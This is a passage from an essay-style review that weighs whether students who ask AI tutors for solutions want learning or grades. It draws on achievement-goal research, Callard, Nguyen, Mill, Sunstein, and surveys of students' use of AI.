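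So the objection refutes the claim that students don't want to learn. It doesn't show that learning is their deeper goal, because the student who values knowledge at 1.2 still wants the marks and the evening more. But it does suggest that her choice could easily change. In Contractor and Reyes's model, better tutoring makes delegation less attractive because a student learns more by doing the work. If good explanations raised the knowledge at stake in the example from 10 units to 12, she would do the work herself, since she values a unit at more than the new threshold of about 1.08. The assistant wouldn't have to refuse her anything. A film student who values a unit of statistics at 0.3 would still ask for the solutions.

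## The view that students have several goals, some still forming

In the worked examples of delegation, each student put one fixed value on a unit of knowledge, so it was always clear whether they would rather learn or have the evening free. Supporters of a third view doubt that students are like this, and think that "learning or the grade?" is a false choice. Some argue that students want several things at once and rank them differently from one course to the next, so the question has an answer for each course but not for the student as a whole. Others argue that students go to university partly to find out what is worth wanting. Some of their goals are therefore only half formed when they ask for a solution, and the question may not have an answer yet, even for that problem set.

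### Wanting to learn and wanting to look able

Many psychologists explain motivation at school through achievement goal theory. A student with a mastery goal wants to understand the material and get better at it. A student with a performance goal cares about how able they look. They may want to show ability, for instance by getting an A (a performance-approach goal), or to hide a lack of it (a performance-avoidance goal). A student with a performance-avoidance goal might ask an AI for solutions because she dreads handing in wrong ones, even if she finds the subject interesting.

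Psychologists at first treated mastery and performance goals as competing outlooks, but later came to think that one student could hold both. In *College Students' Goal Orientations and Achievement*, Mattern (2005) compared the grades of students with different combinations of goals. She studied 143 undergraduates in a required course for trainee teachers. Nearly all were women, and most were in their first year. Three weeks into the term, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with four statements of mastery goals and four of performance-approach goals. Mattern then split the students at the median into high and low scorers on each set.

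| Group | Share of the class | Average course grade (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | 28% | 3.3 |
| High on mastery only | 27% | 3.5 |
| High on performance only | 24% | 3.0 |
| High on neither | 20% | 3.2 |

If the two goals were unrelated, splitting a class this way would put about a quarter of it in each group, which is close to what Mattern found. So in this class, you could tell almost nothing about whether a student wanted to learn from the fact that she wanted to shine. This is a reason not to infer from a student's interest in marks that she has no interest in the subject. The 28% shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because "high" meant high relative to that class. A student who scored 19 out of 28 on mastery counted as low, although her average answer was on the agreeing side of the scale.

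Only the gap between the mastery-only and performance-only groups was statistically significant. Mattern notes that several earlier studies instead found that performance-approach goals were associated with higher grades and that mastery goals were unrelated to grades. It is therefore unclear which goals help students get good marks.

Students answering the questionnaire also never had to choose between learning and the mark. A trainee teacher who strongly agrees with all eight statements might still give up the learning whenever the two conflict, which would make the mark her deeper goal. The theory also isn't much help in understanding the film student. She wants only to pass and doesn't care whether her lecturer thinks she is clever, so she would probably score low on both sets of statements. The scales that measure learning orientation and grade orientation suit her better.

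### The contract a student makes with a course

Supporters of this view need evidence that a student's ranking of goals changes from course to course, to show that students have no single deeper goal. One example is the Surrey student who copied psychology essays and read sociology for pleasure. Another is a finance student who seeks only a grade in the subjects he or she dislikes. Beaty and colleagues, who describe the Surrey student, define an orientation as a relationship between a student and a course, not a trait of the student, so it can change over time. From interviews at Surrey and the Open University, a British distance-learning university, they distinguish four types of orientation, three of which have two forms.

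| Orientation | Interested in the course itself | Using the course as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational | Training for a job | Getting a qualification |
| Academic | Following an intellectual interest | Moving up to the next stage of education |
| Personal | Broadening oneself | Proving that one is capable |
| Social | (none) | Having a good time |

Most students mix two or more of these types, and some of the types don't fit "learning or the grade" at all. Some Open University students who had missed out on university when they were young enrolled to prove to themselves that they could manage a degree. Although they cared more about grades and feedback than about the content, a good mark for an essay written by an AI wouldn't show them that they could do the work. Hints would serve them better than a finished essay, even though learning social science isn't their main goal.

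Beaty and colleagues use the term "study contract" for the bargain students strike with themselves about how much to work and what to get in return. One student needed an upper second, the second-highest class of degree, to train in careers guidance or educational psychology, so she or he worked consistently hard at whatever counted towards the result. The hotel and catering student who doubted that employers valued his degree had the same kind of orientation but coasted. Students may renegotiate these contracts after events such as a work placement or a set of exam results.

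On this account, students succeed if they fulfil their own aims. One Open University student, who had done little at school, enrolled hoping to prove they could stick at something and finished the first year more confident. That year was a success regardless of how much of the course they remembered. The film student also succeeds if she delegates her statistics work, passes and finishes her film.

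A student's contract can rest on a mistake, and the catering student may have been wrong about employers. Beaty and colleagues accept this, and warn that many students will base their contracts on poor information unless universities give them better information. But telling the catering student what employers think is different from telling him that he ought to want a first. In their view, many lecturers assume that every student wants the highest qualification, as the lecturers themselves probably did, and attribute anything less to laziness.

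### What American students say college is for

A much larger set of interviews also found that teachers and students disagreed. For their book *The Real World of College* (2022), the education researchers Wendy Fischman and Howard Gardner studied ten American campuses. They explain in *Mission Possible* (2022) that they interviewed more than 2,000 people, including 500 new students, 500 about to graduate, and several hundred faculty and administrators. They asked each person more than 40 questions and sorted the answers into "mental models" of what college is for.

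Handel (2023), reviewing *The Real World of College*, reports that 45% of students entering college were "transactional", meaning that they had come to improve their prospects of a good job or a place at graduate school. Another 36% were "exploratory" and wanted to try new subjects and activities. Only 16% were "transformational" and hoped to question their own values and beliefs. The remaining 3% were "inertial" and had little idea why they were there. More than three quarters of faculty and administrators held the transformational model.

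These figures give the view some support. About half of the new students had come at least partly to discover interests or values they didn't yet have. But many of the others seem to have arrived with their goals already set. *Is There A "Real World" of College?*, on the book's website, reports that the bulk of students at most colleges take a transactional view, and that most students' views don't shift during college. According to Handel, the transactional and transformational shares were both larger among graduating students, and the transactional share grew more. So students whose goals did settle seem to have chosen careers more often than ideas. This is only a rough guide to how individuals change, because the new and graduating students were separate groups.

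Giving each student one model also hides the variation that Beaty and colleagues found. The film student could be transactional about statistics and exploratory about documentary-making, and asking what college is for wouldn't reveal the difference.

Fischman and Gardner want colleges to put intellectual development first. They argue that the models matter because transactional students tend to have less "higher education capital", their term for the ability to analyse, reflect and communicate. According to Education Next's review, *A Research-Based Case For Transforming College*, they measured this capital in a one-hour interview about the person's experience of college. A student who talks thoughtfully about how college has changed her would probably score well and also count as transformational, so the measure of capital may overlap with the measure of which model a student holds.

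*"The Real World of College," Continued*, in the magazine LearningWell, quotes the researchers as being struck by how many students "really didn't know why they were in college". That is hard to reconcile with a figure of 3%, unless many of the students who said they had come to get a job hadn't thought much about it.

### Trying to value something new

The philosopher Agnes Callard has tried to explain how people can rationally pursue something before they know what is good about it. She calls this aspiration, and her main example is a music class. Katsafanas (2019) recounts the example in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Two students both want a good grade. One would be happy to get it without coming to understand the value of music. The other would refuse any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. This second student can't yet say what she expects to get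 from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony, which a music lover wouldn't need to do.

It is hard to say why the second student listens. If she says she listens because music is valuable, she claims a love of music that she doesn't have, but if she says she does it for the grade, she sounds like the first student. Callard says she has a proleptic reason, which is a reason someone acts on while knowing that their grasp of the value is still defective. Callard thinks this is a single reason that combines what appeals to her now, such as the grade and the chocolate, with the outlook of the person she is trying to become. Someone who fully appreciated music and separately wanted a good grade would already be a music lover, so it would be odd for them to take a music appreciation class.

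Katsafanas isn't convinced that this needs a new kind of reason. He used to detest running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind and got him outside. As he got fitter, running became less unpleasant, he found more to like in it, and eventually he loved it. He thinks ordinary reasons, which changed along the way, explain this. But he doesn't doubt that people try to acquire new values. Supporters of the view that some student goals are still forming don't need to settle what to call the reasons, because they need only show that some students are trying to acquire new values.

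Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that university students in general are aspirants, at least when they study the liberal arts. She distinguishes aspiration, in which people try to acquire a value, from self-cultivation, in which they change themselves to serve a value they already hold. Her example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism because she already valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary served meat. The trainee nurse is also cultivating himself, because he wants the method for the sake of patients he already cares about, whereas the music student is trying to acquire the value itself.

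Callard thinks students come partly to learn what to want, so she doesn't see them as consumers, who would already know. She also says it would be "false and offensive" to claim that she knows better than her students what a flourishing life is for them, so she doesn't think teachers can decide what is good for them, as they could for young children. Students need help, but they have to work out for themselves what to value. Callard's best teacher used to respond to her comments in class with "Another sentence", and she would be surprised to find that she had one. A tutor that asked the music student for another sentence about the symphony might help her in the same way.

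Callard teaches philosophy, a subject that few students have met before university, so she may see more aspirants than a statistics lecturer does. Her description doesn't fit very well with the 45% of new students who came for the job prospects. It may also fit a student in some courses but not others. The film student could be an aspirant in her documentary seminar and a consumer in statistics.

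### When the grade replaces the reason for studying

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in students whose values have shrunk. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this happens:

1. Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or is still developing them.
2. An institution or a technology presents a simpler version, often a number.
3. The person adopts that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

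In an interview that Daily Nous quotes in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen gives the example of people who go to school because they love education but become obsessed with their GPA. Nguyen himself took up philosophy because he loved questions like the meaning of life, but he became obsessed with moving up the rankings of journals and departments and ended up writing philosophy that bored him.

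Captured people don't always notice. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a student judges whether she has understood something by her mark, and chooses her next essay topic accordingly. Asking her what she values would not reveal the problem, because she still sincerely says that she studies in order to understand.

Nguyen thinks that grades make poor personal values because they are shaped by what institutions need. In written comments, he could tell a nursing student and a future lawyer different things to suit their different aims. An admissions office couldn't sort thousands of such comments, but it can sort GPAs in seconds. He cites the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that standardised grades developed to suit administrators and employers. A student who makes her GPA her aim is therefore judging herself by a measure that other people designed for their own purposes.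 Nguyen doesn't think this is always wrong, since simple values save effort. But they are less likely to suit her, even if she adopted them willingly.

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) adds a comparison with games. Rothfeld (2026) writes in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* that Nguyen wants to explain why scores are liberating in games and deadening in institutions. Part of his answer, in Yascha Mounk's interview *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, is that a goal differs from a purpose. When friends play cards, the goal is to win but the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses can still have a good evening. Players who stop having fun can change the rules or play something else. A student can't do that with her GPA, because employers can use it only if it means roughly the same for everyone.

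Nguyen also says in the interview that scores can get people started. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb routes with higher difficulty ratings. To do so he had to pay attention to how he moved, and he discovered that movement could be beautiful. After about five years he stopped improving, and chasing the ratings began to spoil climbing for him. He switched to climbing moderate routes as elegantly as he could.

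### What the wish for a grade might mean

Callard's account suggests treating the music student's wish for a good grade as a support that keeps her listening until the music alone is enough. Meanwhile, she needs help finding more in the music. Nguyen's account suggests asking where the wish came from, and whether she now picks the pieces that are easiest to write about for marks. If she does, her request for a finished essay may come more from how the university measures her than from anything she has worked out for herself. His climbing story suggests that a score that helps someone at first can later trap them.

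An assistant that sees the student as an aspirant can build on a wish she already has, however weak. If it sees her as captured by grades, it has a reason to distrust her requests and is more inclined to override her. But Nguyen's account also casts doubt on the university's motives. The university awards the grades, and may then pay for a tutor that withholds answers on the grounds that students really want to learn. If grades have captured its students, the university could change how it grades, whereas the tutor leaves the grades in place and makes them harder to earn.

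Nguyen would also have reason to worry about a tutor that assumed every student's goal was learning. He argues that central decision-makers can serve only the average person, because they know too little about individuals. A tutor that gave millions of students the same goal would be giving them another ready-made value.

Not everyone who works for grades is captured. Nguyen says that law school heads may chase rankings because donations depend on them, while their own values stay the same. The Kansas student who complained about grades without learning was probably under similar pressure. Students who learned from their parents and schoolteachers to put grades first are more likely to have been captured. They may never have had a richer value for the grade to replace, but Nguyen's definition also covers people who adopt the simple value as a shortcut.

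### How a student could show that the goal is her own

Both accounts are easy to misuse to dismiss what a student says about her own goals. If the film student says she only wants to pass statistics, a lecturer who has read Callard could reply that her appreciation of the subject hasn't formed yet. If she says she has thought about it and doesn't expect it to form, a lecturer who has read Nguyen could reply that the grading system has captured her. Insisting won't help her, because Nguyen accepts that captured people can be wholehearted about their values. Asking her about her goals is pointless if no answer could count against the lecturer's theory.

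The best reply is that both accounts set conditions that a student can fail to meet. Callard's second music student would turn down a good grade that came without any appreciation of music, whereas the film student would gladly accept a pass that came without any appreciation of statistics, so she isn't an aspirant in that course. The chance that she will come to love statistics one day doesn't make her one, because almost anyone might come to love almost anything. Callard also says that aspiration is the aspirant's own work, so a value that only the lecturer is working towards doesn't count.

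A student counts as value-captured only if the grade has come to dominate her decisions. Nguyen doesn't count people who use a metric as a tool and keep checking whether it serves them. His example is someone who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a high-ranked law school would bring influence, but would trade some of that rank for a school that teaches activist work. The film student is similar. She wants a pass for the sake of her degree, but gives up any marks above it for time on her rough cut. Another student has a secure job offer, yet drops the course he was most looking forward to because it might lower a GPA that nobody will check. If he can't say what the GPA is for, Nguyen would have good grounds for calling him captured.

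Students can also ask themselves this question. Rothfeld describes one who went to a lecture by Nguyen, thought about her step count, weight and test scores, asked whether this was the game she wanted to be playing, and decided it wasn't.

These conditions must apply to every student, including those who ask for hints. Someone who does an exercise every night to keep up a streak in a language app may be as captured as someone who chases marks, so a lecturer who looks for capture only among students who want grades has assumed the conclusion.

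The evidence is also hard to collect. Students may give the respectable answer, and application capture means that even a sincere answer can be wrong. Better evidence comes from what students do over several months, such as which courses they choose and what they give up when their interests and their marks conflict. A personal tutor who has known the film student for two years might have seen enough to judge.

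## The view that an assistant should not judge a student's goals

Even if a survey found that nine in ten students want to learn, people who hold this view would object to an assistant that acted on that figure when a competent adult had clearly asked for something else. If the film student writes "solve this", they think the assistant should solve it, unless it has a reason to refuse other than her own good. It may warn her about what she will miss, but it should let her decide.

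People who hold this view would defer even to a student who is making a mistake, so they don't have to show that wanting the grade is rational. They rely partly on John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty and partly on a recent dispute among economists about whether anyone can work out what a person would want if she thought clearly.

### Mill on who should decide

Mill argued that adults know their own circumstances best and also have the most at stake in their own affairs. The film student has to live with her degree and her film, while the people who design her tutor will probably never hear how either turned out. Mill would let others press advice on her but leave the final decision to her. He thought the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others force them to do what is supposedly good for them.

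Mill's point about knowledge weakens as assistants learn more about their users. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec added guidance on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. An assistant that had helped the film student for two years might know that she failed a quiz in March and always regrets putting off her work. Mill's point about stakes would still hold, because she would be the one who lived with the result.

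Mill was writing about adults of ordinary understanding, so his argument doesn't support a fourteen-year-old who wants an assistant to do her algebra. He also limited the argument to conduct that mainly affects the person concerned. He thought society shouldn't punish anyone just for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. The trainee nurse will be in a similar position if patients come to rely on a method he never learned.

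Mill was less sure about people who make money from other people's bad choices, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He thought the case for restricting them had considerable force but didn't decide whether it justified punishing them while gamblers went free. His uncertainty is awkward for AI companies that defer to students, because they profit when students delegate their work. A firm that advertises finished essays in exam week is closer to the gambling-house keeper than a firm whose general-purpose model answers whatever people ask it.

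### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein looked for ways to help people choose better without taking any choices away. A nudge is a change in how someone presents the options, such as a reminder or a default. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein doesn't deny that nudges are paternalistic, but he explains that this test limits what paternalists may do.

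A tutor that starts with a hint and gives the solution to anyone who asks again is using a nudge. Refusing outright isn't a nudge because it removes the option, so anyone who defends refusal with this test is applying it to something other than a nudge. Sunstein distinguishes three situations, and students can be in any of them.

| The chooser's situation | Sunstein's example | A similar student |
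|---|---|---|
| Already wants the outcome | Luke forgets his heart medicine and is glad when his doctor texts him | The nurse wants to master the method and is glad of a reminder to practise |
| Admits to a self-control problem | Joan wants to drink less but finds it hard | A student wants to do her own work but gives in every Thursday |
| Has no settled preference beforehand | Mary is content with whichever health plan she starts on | A first-year has no opinion about statistics and would be content with hints or solutions |

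The test works well for Luke and Joan. Sunstein concedes that it gives no single answer for Mary, because she will approve of whichever plan she starts on, cheap or expensive. Similarly, a first-year who gets only hints may be glad in June that she learned some statistics, but if she gets solutions, she may be glad that she had time to join a choir. A developer who asks students whether they were glad of a hint therefore also needs to ask students who got the answer whether they were glad of that. When the test gives no single answer, Sunstein would either investigate people's welfare directly or look at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose. Those are sensible ways to set a default, but they don't reveal this student's own judgement.

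It is also unclear how many people are like Joan. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this sets the bar very low, and that Sunstein's question opened with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count people who use tools to restrain themselves. He mentions a betting firm with a "panic button" that locks gamblers out for a while. The button led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week among 2.7 million online users, or roughly one for every 900. For students, the comparable figure would be the share who switch on a study mode and leave it on when a deadline is close. Those students have asked for hints, so nobody who holds this view would object to giving them hints.

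### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the method that many economists use to work out what people really want. It goes roughly like this:

1. The economist notices that someone's choices change with something that seems irrelevant, such as the layout of a menu.
2. The economist treats the inconsistency as a sign of error.
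3. The economist works out what the person would have chosen with full attention, all the relevant information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control.
4. The economist takes this to be the person's true preference, and may recommend steering the person towards it.

Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They think it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults reveals what the agent wanted all along. But economists who use the method don't explain how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

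One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and then considered selling it valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Removing someone's reasoning errors needn't reveal a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but makes no errors. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. Similarly, if the film student reasoned perfectly, she could know how much statistics she would learn tonight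 and how much better her rough cut would be if she worked on that instead, but she might still not know which matters more.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same energy at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. A student who wants only to pass, and skips the problem set because she wrongly thinks the exam won't cover it, has made a similar mistake, which an assistant can correct by telling her that the exam will cover it.

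*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they reason. This may work as a general defence of the method, but it doesn't help much with the film student. If she feels torn, she could make her attitudes fit together by giving up the evening or by caring less about statistics, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

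### What this student would want on reflection

The same problem affects the argument that a student would choose to learn if she reflected calmly. Someone has to decide which facts she considers, how long she thinks and who advises her, and each decision can change what she chooses.

If the assistant tells the film student that the final exam tests the same method, she may ask for hints. If it adds that most of last year's students passed after a weekend of revision, she may go back to wanting solutions. Both facts could be true. Giving her every relevant fact wouldn't solve the problem, because she can't keep them all equally in mind, and the ones she dwells on will influence her more.

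Given five more minutes to think, she would still be thinking about midnight. Given a week, she might think about the whole course. After ten years she would know whether she ever needed statistics, but by then her values may have changed, partly because of what she chose to study. Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later and picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch.

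Advice can also affect which goal a student favors. A lecturer might describe former students who wished they had worked harder, while a film editor might say that nobody has ever asked about her marks. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation, so he does whatever his doctor advises. Sugden adds that Thomas might change his mind again just before surgery if he read a website with the opposite advice.

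So whoever chooses what the student reflects on can influence what she concludes. A company that sells tutors to schools has a reason to include the exam and the lecturer, while one that sells finished essays would rather she thought about the free evening and the editor.

This doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose approach Infante and colleagues discuss, would rely on preferences that stay the same when the circumstances of the choice change, and accept ambiguity elsewhere. The nurse would probably choose to learn the method whichever facts he considered, however long he thought and whoever advised him, so it is fair to say that he would want this on reflection. The film student's answer keeps changing, so she may have no reflective preference for an assistant to respect, only her request. But both of them sent the assistant the same eight words, so it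 can't tell them apart.

### Conly's case for stopping people

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that respecting people's choices often leaves them worse off by their own standards. If someone is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't believe her warning, she will grab his arm. She argues that many everyday choices are similar, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking, and telling them the facts often doesn't stop them. Most smokers, she says, wish they had never started, so she would ban cigarettes. She rejects nudges because they manipulate people and still let them choose badly. Her aim is to help people reach their own goals, so she is defending a coercive form of means paternalism.

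Conly's argument works best for the nurse. He wants to learn, but he predictably won't if he decides one night at a time. He may also have already heard and ignored every warning. He would take little comfort in the lack of interference if he ended the term unable to use the method.

However, Conly defends laws that elected governments pass to prevent gravely harmful choices. She says these weaknesses don't entitle one group to rule another, because everyone has them. Students don't elect the companies that make their tutors, and skipping one problem set is much less harmful than drinking anti-freeze. Conly also judges each intervention by whether it does more good than harm. If an assistant refuses to help the nurse and he opens another one, he has lost ten minutes and learned nothing from the refusal.

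The film student is a harder case for Conly because the student knows what she is giving up. Conly could reply that the student knows this only as motorcyclists without helmets know about head injuries, without really appreciating it. But Conly admits that there is no neutral account of what it takes to be informed. She concludes that we should stop trying to distinguish correcting ignorance from overriding an informed choice, and should compare advantages and disadvantages instead. Someone other than the student would then decide how much statistics is worth compared with editing. The student may care about both, so an assistant could impose its own weighting and still claim to be serving her goals.

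### Whether answering at once is neutral

Another reply is that an assistant can't avoid influencing students. Thaler and Sunstein make this argument about a cafeteria. The director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and customers will eat more of whatever is there. Since the customers have no firm preferences, they think she should arrange the food for the customers' good, and they call the anti-paternalist alternative incoherent. Defenders of AI tutors can argue that instant answers shape students too. After a term of being given solutions, the nurse is less able to do the problems himself, so how the assistant treated him in September is part of the reason for his request in December.

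This is a good objection to any company that claims to have no influence on its users. But the cafeteria director has to guess because her customers haven't told her what they want. If one of them asks for cake and she brings him fruit, she is overriding his request, not just arranging the counter. So the argument applies mainly to vague requests, such as "help me with this problem set", and to design decisions, such as where to put the button for study mode. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's best guess when nobody has specified a preference, and users can override them.

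Infante and colleagues suggest that economists stop addressing their advice to a benevolent planner and think of public officials as agents who work for citizens. Citizens may know that their choices vary with the context and still want their agents to respect them. A student could want the same from an assistant. Sunstein's model of good paternalism is a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver can but lets the driver pick the destination. Sugden doubts that this is paternalism at all, because people who use a GPS have asked for its help. Either way, drivers wouldn't want a GPS to replace the destination they chose with one that is better for them.

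### Refusing in order to protect the grade

A school can forbid students to delegate their work to an AI without judging anyone's goals. Employers use grades to choose between applicants, patients depend on nurses whose certificates are accurate, and students who did their own work compete with those who didn't. If students hand in an AI's work as their own, their grades mislead all these people. A school that forbids delegation for this reason, and tells its AI tutor to withhold solutions, is protecting other people. Mill's argument for liberty doesn't apply here, because the student's conduct affects more than herself.

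This reason applies to the film student, who wants only the grade, as much as to the nurse. It even applies to the night-shift student, whose mark would be accurate, because the school can't tell that student from a classmate who understands nothing. The school benefits too, but it can admit this, and students can check whether the reason applies to a given piece of work.

Delegating work to an AI often misleads nobody. Employers learn nothing about a student from ungraded practice problems, and the same is true of exercises done by someone learning Spanish alone at home. If a course permits AI and employers know that, its grades don't mislead them about how students did the work. A school or company that still withholds answers in these cases needs a reason other than protecting employers. If that reason is the student's own good, all the objections to judging what is good for a student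 apply.

Exams taken without AI also weaken the case for policing homework. Mill wanted the state to ensure that children learned by holding public examinations, while parents decided how to teach them. He also thought degrees should go to everyone who passed the test. If an unaided test carries all the marks in statistics, the university will find out what the film student can do, whether or not she did the problem sets herself. If problem sets carry a tenth of the marks, the university has a fairly weak reason to forbid her from delegating them.

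Protecting the grade doesn't explain why a tutor should give hints, either. A tutor that replied only that the course forbids AI solutions would protect it equally well. A general-purpose assistant often can't tell whether there is a grade to protect. "Due at midnight" suggests that the work will be graded, but it doesn't show what the course allows.

### How far OpenAI's reasoning applies

OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It says its own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and would violate the spec if it insisted on an ethical justification first.

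OpenAI is talking about the good of society, which is different from the good of the film student. A model could try to judge what is good for her by her own aims, without taking a position on how anyone else should live. OpenAI also needs some idea of what is good for users, because it has committed to optimising responses for their benefit rather than for revenue. So its reluctance to judge what is good for society doesn't rule out judging what is good for a user.

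But some of the reasoning carries over. People disagree about what makes a good education as much as about what makes a good society. A company that decided for millions of students when it is worth struggling with a problem would be making education policy, even if it only meant to help each of them. OpenAI also says that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer, which is close to Mill's point about knowledge.

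OpenAI published this explanation in March 2026, seven months before it revised the spec. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one, philosophically and in practice, so the reasoning probably still applies. In the March explanation, OpenAI also describes additional safeguards for users under 18. A fourteen-year-old who asks for her algebra answers may therefore be owed less deference than the film student, as Mill would have expected.

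## What students say they want, and what others say of them

If the film student's request doesn't show what she wants most, we can ask her. Psychologists have been asking students for more than forty years whether they study to learn or to get marks, and newer surveys cover what students want from AI. Teachers, classmates, universities and companies also say what students want, and their answers often differ from the students' own.

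### Two scores instead of one

Many of these studies use a questionnaire called LOGO, short for "learning orientation" and "grade orientation". Landrum and Garza (2016) explain in *What's in a Name?* that the psychologist James Eison created it in 1981 and that its items covered only attitudes. A student could sincerely agree that learning matters most but never read beyond the reading list. So Eison, Howard Pollio and Ohmer Milton soon produced LOGO II, which also asks about behaviour and has 16 items on learning and 16 on grades. Students rate the attitude items from "strongly disagree" to "agree strongly", and the behaviour items from "never" to "always".

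Davidson, Beck and Silver (1999), in *Development and Validation of Scores on a Measure of Six Academic Orientations*, quote "I buy books for courses other than those I am actually taking" as an item that counts towards learning orientation, and "I think grades provide me a good goal to work toward" as one that counts towards grade orientation.

LOGO II gives each student one score for how much they care about learning and another for how much they care about grades. A single scale from learning to grades would put the trainee nurse, who wants to learn the method and also needs to pass, in the middle with a student who cares about neither.

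The two scores can still be related. In *The Relations of Learning and Grade Orientations to Academic Performance* (Beck, Rorrer-Woody and Pierce, 1991), 110 students in two introductory psychology classes took LOGO II, and those who scored higher on learning orientation tended to score lower on grade orientation. On average, the students didn't lean strongly towards either, scoring about 2.9 out of 5 per item for learning and 2.7 for grades. They reported only moderate interest in learning even though Beck, who taught both classes, would be marking their tests.

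Beck and his co-authors also found that the more grade-oriented students had lower marks, even after allowing for their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One explanation they discuss is that students with weaker skills have to think about grades because they are in danger of failing. If so, a high score for grade orientation partly reflects the student's risk of failing. The trainee teachers in Missouri who had to keep a GPA of 2.75 might well have scored high for grade orientation, however much they wanted to learn to teach.

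Attempts to sort students into types by their scores have produced conflicting results. Saint Paul University's *Are You Learning or Grade Oriented?* (2024), a guide for instructors, describes students who score high on both learning and grade orientation as relatively less able and craving concrete information about how they are doing. According to the guide, this surprised the researchers, who had expected keen students who needed high marks to enter a profession. But Landrum and Garza cite a study in which the students who scored high on both had the highest GPAs.

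The guide adds that nobody has the same orientation in every course, which fits the interviews at Surrey. Davidson and colleagues seem to disagree. They wrote a related questionnaire and found fairly stable scores when they retested 59 students four months later, after the students' courses had changed. But most of the items ask about courses and studying in general, so the questionnaire could easily miss differences between courses.

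### Attitudes and habits

Adding questions about behaviour was useful because students' habits often don't match their attitudes. For *A Comparison of Cheating and Learning/Grade Orientation*, Davis, Noble and colleagues (1994) gave LOGO II to 2,239 American college students and 80 Australian ones. The Americans expressed learning-oriented attitudes but reported significantly fewer learning-oriented behaviours and significantly more grade-oriented ones than the Australians. More of the Americans also admitted to cheating in college.

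The Americans may not have valued learning as much as they said, but students' habits also depend on their courses and circumstances. A student with a quiz every Friday has less time to read around the subject than one with a single exam in June, and a student who works nights has less money for books that aren't required. The comparison also included only 80 Australians, and students reported their own "behaviours".

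Landrum and Garza measured the link between attitudes and behaviours in 159 students at an American university, and found a correlation of 0.31 for learning and 0.32 for grades. Differences in students' attitudes to learning therefore accounted for only about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in their learning habits. An assistant can infer little about how a student studies from the student saying that learning matters.

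They also ran a small experiment in which every student read the same written assignment, but some saw it called a "journal", others a "quiz" and others an "exam". Students with strong learning attitudes rated all three as more important than other students did, and their ratings followed the usual order, with the exam highest and the journal lowest. Students with strong learning habits rated the journal highest. So strong habits were a sign that a student took work seriously when its name didn't suggest a test, while strong attitudes were mostly a sign that a student said everything was important. The result is suggestive at best, because the assignment was imaginary and only one in eight of the students invited took part.

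The people who write such questionnaires also have opinions about what students should want. In the questionnaire by Davidson and colleagues, a student who admits to doing just enough work for the grade she needs scores higher on "academic apathy", which lowers her total for "adaptiveness". The film student would readily admit to this in statistics, but she does it to save effort for her rough cut, not out of apathy. The psychologists had reason to expect apathy to go with poor marks, but a low score for adaptiveness makes her sound badly adjusted when she may only have different priorities from theirs.

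### What students say they want from AI

Students generally describe their use of AI in ways that suggest they want to learn. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) surveyed students at a selective American college. More than 80% used AI for their studies. They reported using it mainly for help with learning, such as explanations and feedback, but also to automate tasks such as writing essays.

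A British survey that asked for reasons is harder to interpret. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Students could pick as many reasons as they liked for being more likely to use AI. These were some of their answers:

| Reason for using AI | Share of students |
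|---|---|
| To improve the quality of my work | 47% |
| To save me time | 45% |
| To get instant support | 38% |
| To get personalised support | 31% |
| I learn more if I use AI than if I don't | 19% |
| Because other students use AI | 14% |

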